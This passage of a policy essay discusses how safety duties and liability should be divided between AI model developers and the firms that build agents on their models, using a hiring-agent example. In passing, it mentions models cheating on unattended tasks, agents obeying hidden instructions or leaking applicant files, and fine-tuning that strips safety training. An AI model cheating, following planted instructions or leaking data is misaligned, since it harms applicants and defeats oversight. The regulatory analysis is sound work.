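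Negotiating the revenue split does not reliably prevent a minimum safety requirement from lowering safety either. In one of the paper's worked examples, the companies settle the split after they learn that the product must reach a safety level of 0.49, and they choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The developer's share rises from half to almost 88%, the specialist makes no profit, and safety still ends up at 0.49, slightly below the unregulated level.

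The loss of safety depends on the developer's share of revenue. With an equal split, the product can become up to a quarter less safe. If the developer gets only a tenth, the lowest floor that backfires is 0.475, so the loss is at most 5%. The hiring agent's maker may be closer to this second case. If its 40 employers each pay $750 a month, it takes in $30,000 and pays the model's supplier $3,000. A monthly bill is not quite a share of revenue, but the comparison suggests that the developer has little to gain from this one customer by skimping on safety. A developer whose model makes up most of a product's value has much more to gain.

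Other assumptions matter as much as the revenue split:

- **Either company can do the work.** In the game, the specialist can make up for anything the developer leaves out, if it spends enough. A real integrator can limit what an agent is able to do, but it cannot easily train away a model's tendency to cheat. If inspectors really test the finished product, a developer that leaves such a fault in place risks losing its customer, which weakens the temptation to do less. But if the integrator assesses its own product, it may miss the fault and sign the declaration anyway.
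- **The specialist never makes things worse.** Safety can only go up as the model moves along the chain. Fine-tuning can in fact damage a model's safety training, which Laufer and colleagues acknowledge and leave for later work.
- **There is one developer and one specialist.** A specialist that can choose among several developers might switch to a safer one, and public safety tests would help it choose. Laufer and colleagues don't yet know how competition would change the result.
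- **Safety pays.** If customers would pay nothing extra for it, neither company in the game would invest in safety without a rule. A weak rule could not backfire then, because there would be nothing to lose.

In the Fast Company Middle East article, Laufer writes that the model does not measure any existing law and that governments cannot use it to choose between audits, taxes and liability. The model contains no data on real companies, so it is a reason to look for the effect, not evidence that developers are already cutting back.

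The EU's AI Act is a possible test case. From December 2027, it will set requirements for the finished hiring agent, while the developer of an ordinary general-purpose model mainly has to supply documentation. Whether these requirements count as weak in the game depends on how carefully companies would have built hiring agents without them, which nobody has measured.

### Putting integrators first

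The best argument for placing the main duty on integrators is Narayanan and Kapoor's, that harm depends mostly on how the AI is used. The integrator is also among the last companies to change the product before it affects anyone. Robot law follows this logic, and it works tolerably well there.

Someone who holds this view also has a fair answer to the game, because only weak rules on the specialist backfire. If the finished product has to reach 1.0, it does so without any floor for the developer, as the fourth row of the table shows. The regulator could therefore set a strict standard for the specialist and none for the developer.

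The drawback, shown in the same row, is that the developer does just enough to keep the specialist from dropping out and takes all of the profit. A specialist with no profit has no margin for a failed test or a lost customer, so in a real market many would leave or never start. Those that stayed would mostly be large companies or developers that build their own products.

Stricter rules also don't help an integrator find a fault it has no way to detect. Laufer gives the example of a company that builds software to summarise doctors' notes. The company can check the summaries against real clinical cases, but it cannot easily identify weaknesses inherited from the underlying model. A stricter rule would make it spend more on the checks it already knows how to do.

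### Putting developers first

Some harms happen before any integrator is involved. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, describe how, in the summer of 2026, AI companies' badly designed experiments led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. No duty on integrators could have prevented these attacks, because the AI companies had not yet released the models involved.

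Another reason to start with developers is that there are few enough for a regulator to get to know each one. A handful of companies make the most capable models, while thousands build on them.

A third argument is that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating what their models might do. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, makes this argument in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), noting that society relies heavily on the developers themselves for this knowledge.

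Suppose a developer suspects that its model ranks people with career breaks too low. If it runs a test and confirms the suspicion, it has to fix the fault or risk having its own report used against it in court. If it never runs the test, an injured person has to establish the fault some other way. A developer that thinks mainly about lawsuits may therefore prefer not to test. A court might treat the failure to test as careless in itself, which gives the developer a reason to test, but the injured person would first have to persuade the court that a reasonable developer would have run that particular test.

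Ramakrishnan defends negligence, the ordinary American claim that somebody failed to take reasonable care, as the main basis for lawsuits against model developers, but proposes extending it in two ways. Courts would allow claims for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. They would also let a case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something like an intentional crime, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect. If an agent sent an applicant's files to a stranger, the applicant would then not have to show which step in the model's training went wrong.

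Ramakrishnan thinks no change in liability law can cure developers' reluctance to investigate risks. Ramakrishnan's remedy is rules that apply before harm occurs, with government bodies or credibly neutral experts that have the power to make sure developers look for risks properly and reduce them. The reasoning seems to apply to integrators too, since a small company is no more likely than a large one to want a record of its own agent's discrimination. The problem is most pressing for developers because nobody else can do their tests for them.

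The main objection to making developers primarily responsible for safety is that a developer that must answer for uses it cannot foresee may forbid many of them. Laufer and colleagues add that rules for developers alone could give a "free pass" to specialists that make money from harmful uses.

In Laufer and colleagues' game, with equal revenue shares, the developer drops out if the safety floor for its model is higher than about 0.68. A floor for the developer alone can therefore raise the finished product's safety only to about 0.93, the level the specialist chooses at that point. With floors for both companies, the product's safety can reach 2.0 before the product stops being worth making. But Laufer and colleagues found no backfiring when the rule applied to the developer alone, so a regulator that can manage only one rule, and is unsure how strict to make it, takes less risk by starting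 with the developer.

### Dividing duties by control and knowledge

Most legal writers prefer some division of safety duties. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) proposes dividing them according to four principles, namely control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The more control a company has over how an AI system works, the more it should do to prevent harm. A company should also deal with the harms it can reasonably foresee. On this basis, Teichmann makes developers responsible for the transparency and safety of the model itself, and makes the companies that adapt or use it responsible for managing risk in their own setting.

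For some hazards, the principles of foresight and control assign responsibility to the same company. The hiring agent's maker can foresee that its agent might email the wrong files, and it controls the email connector, so it is responsible for preventing this. The model's developer can foresee that the model may cheat on unattended tasks, and it controls the training, so it is responsible for preventing that.

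The principles can also assign responsibility to different companies. A developer that releases its model for anyone to download gives up control over what happens next, which is how Teichmann explains the AI Act's lighter rules for such models. But the developer still knows more than anyone else about how it trained the model, so it would be responsible under a test based on knowledge but not under one based on control. A test based on benefit, in the everyday sense of who earns money from the product, might make a third company responsible.

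Reed and colleagues also want to divide responsibility by what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The business that uses the AI would keep the leading role, and the companies behind it would share responsibility where they helped create the risk. For example, a bank that uses an agent to handle complaints would still answer to its regulator first, but the regulator could also look at the firm that built the agent and the developer of its model.

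They argue for doing this now because regulators have traditionally assumed that the person in charge of an activity can foresee and control its risks, and an autonomous agent weakens both abilities.

Dividing duties by principle is fair, but it can leave each company unsure what it has to do. If a court will weigh everyone's contribution after an accident, the developer and the integrator may each hope that the other's tests will look like the decisive ones. A shared duty can then lead each company to wait for the other to act, as Laufer and colleagues describe. Their result supports setting a separate minimum for each company, fixed in advance and specific enough for an outsider to check. For example, a developer might have to publish how often its model obeys hidden instructions under an agreed test, and an integrator might have to show that its agent can write only to the applicant whose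 file is open. Neither could meet its requirement by pointing to the other's work.

### How far to regulate the companies that adapt models

Governments that already regulate AI developers still have to decide how to treat the companies that build on those developers' models. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out the options in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, focusing on the EU and the UK. They define a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's foundation model. Adding software around the model counts as a modification, so the hiring agent's maker is included. The definition excludes companies that use a model as it comes.

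The game leaves out their main worry, which is that a company further along the chain can undo the developer's safety work or make a model more capable of harm. This need not cost much. Williams and colleagues cite research on ways of improving a model after its original training. Most of the methods raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

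There are also many such companies. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when the paper came out, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Yet Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm caused by a modification. They suspect this is partly because the link is hard to prove.

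They compare three approaches, which a government could combine:

| Approach | Reasons for it | Reasons against it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers directly | Reaches the company that made the risky change | Very many and very different companies; heavy burden on small ones; they may know too little about the model to comply |
| Make the original developer guard against risky modifications | Few companies, with the money and skill to act | Cannot cover every modification; may lead developers to forbid too much; the regulator cannot step in directly if the safeguards fail |
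| Add no new rules, but publish guidance or clarify how liability law applies | Keeps regulation narrow | May not be enough |

A safety rule could cost small firms the most relative to their revenue while they are the least able to comply with it. A €50,000 testing programme would take a tenth of the yearly revenue of a company that earns €500,000 but would barely affect a large developer's budget. Small firms also tend to rent their models, which makes it harder for them to discover that a change has weakened a safeguard, or to repair it.

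For this reason Williams and colleagues would regulate a downstream developer only if its modification has raised a risk to an unacceptable level, or is sufficiently likely to have done so. Adding a rule for that company to those for the original developer must also meaningfully reduce the risk.

The first condition is hard to write into law. Companies can check a specific criterion for themselves, such as the amount of computation spent on the modification, but it goes out of date as methods improve. A general criterion, such as having reason to believe that a modification is dangerous, lasts longer but leaves companies unsure whether it applies to them.

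Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start with voluntary guidance for both the original developers of AI models and the downstream companies that modify them. When governments regulate the original developers, the rules should include some duty to guard against risky modifications. Governments should also monitor downstream companies and be ready to impose targeted duties, such as testing modified models for new dangerous abilities and reporting incidents, on those that can still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

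This order fits the game fairly well because it starts with the company for which regulation does not backfire. It would probably not apply to the hiring agent's maker, because the examples that most concern Williams and colleagues are cyberattacks, biological weapons and sexual deepfakes. An unfair ranking would still fall under discrimination law and rules for particular uses, such as those in the AI Act.

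### Singapore and Colorado

Singapore has relied on guidance. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents, aimed mainly at the organisations that deploy them. It recommends that they limit an agent's access and tools before deployment, keep named people accountable for it, and agree with their suppliers on who does what. An employer that followed this advice would ask the hiring agent's developer useful questions, but the framework does not require the developer to answer. Whether a small employer got answers would therefore depend on its bargaining power.

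Colorado's 2024 AI law required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. "Developer" meant whoever made the high-risk system, so in the hiring example the duties would have fallen on the agent's maker and the employer, and probably not on the company that trained the model. Laufer and colleagues warn about a similar arrangement, in which requirements apply at the end of the chain but not at the start. The legislature postponed the duties and then rewrote the law in May 2026, before they took effect, so there is no evidence from Colorado of how model developers would have responded.
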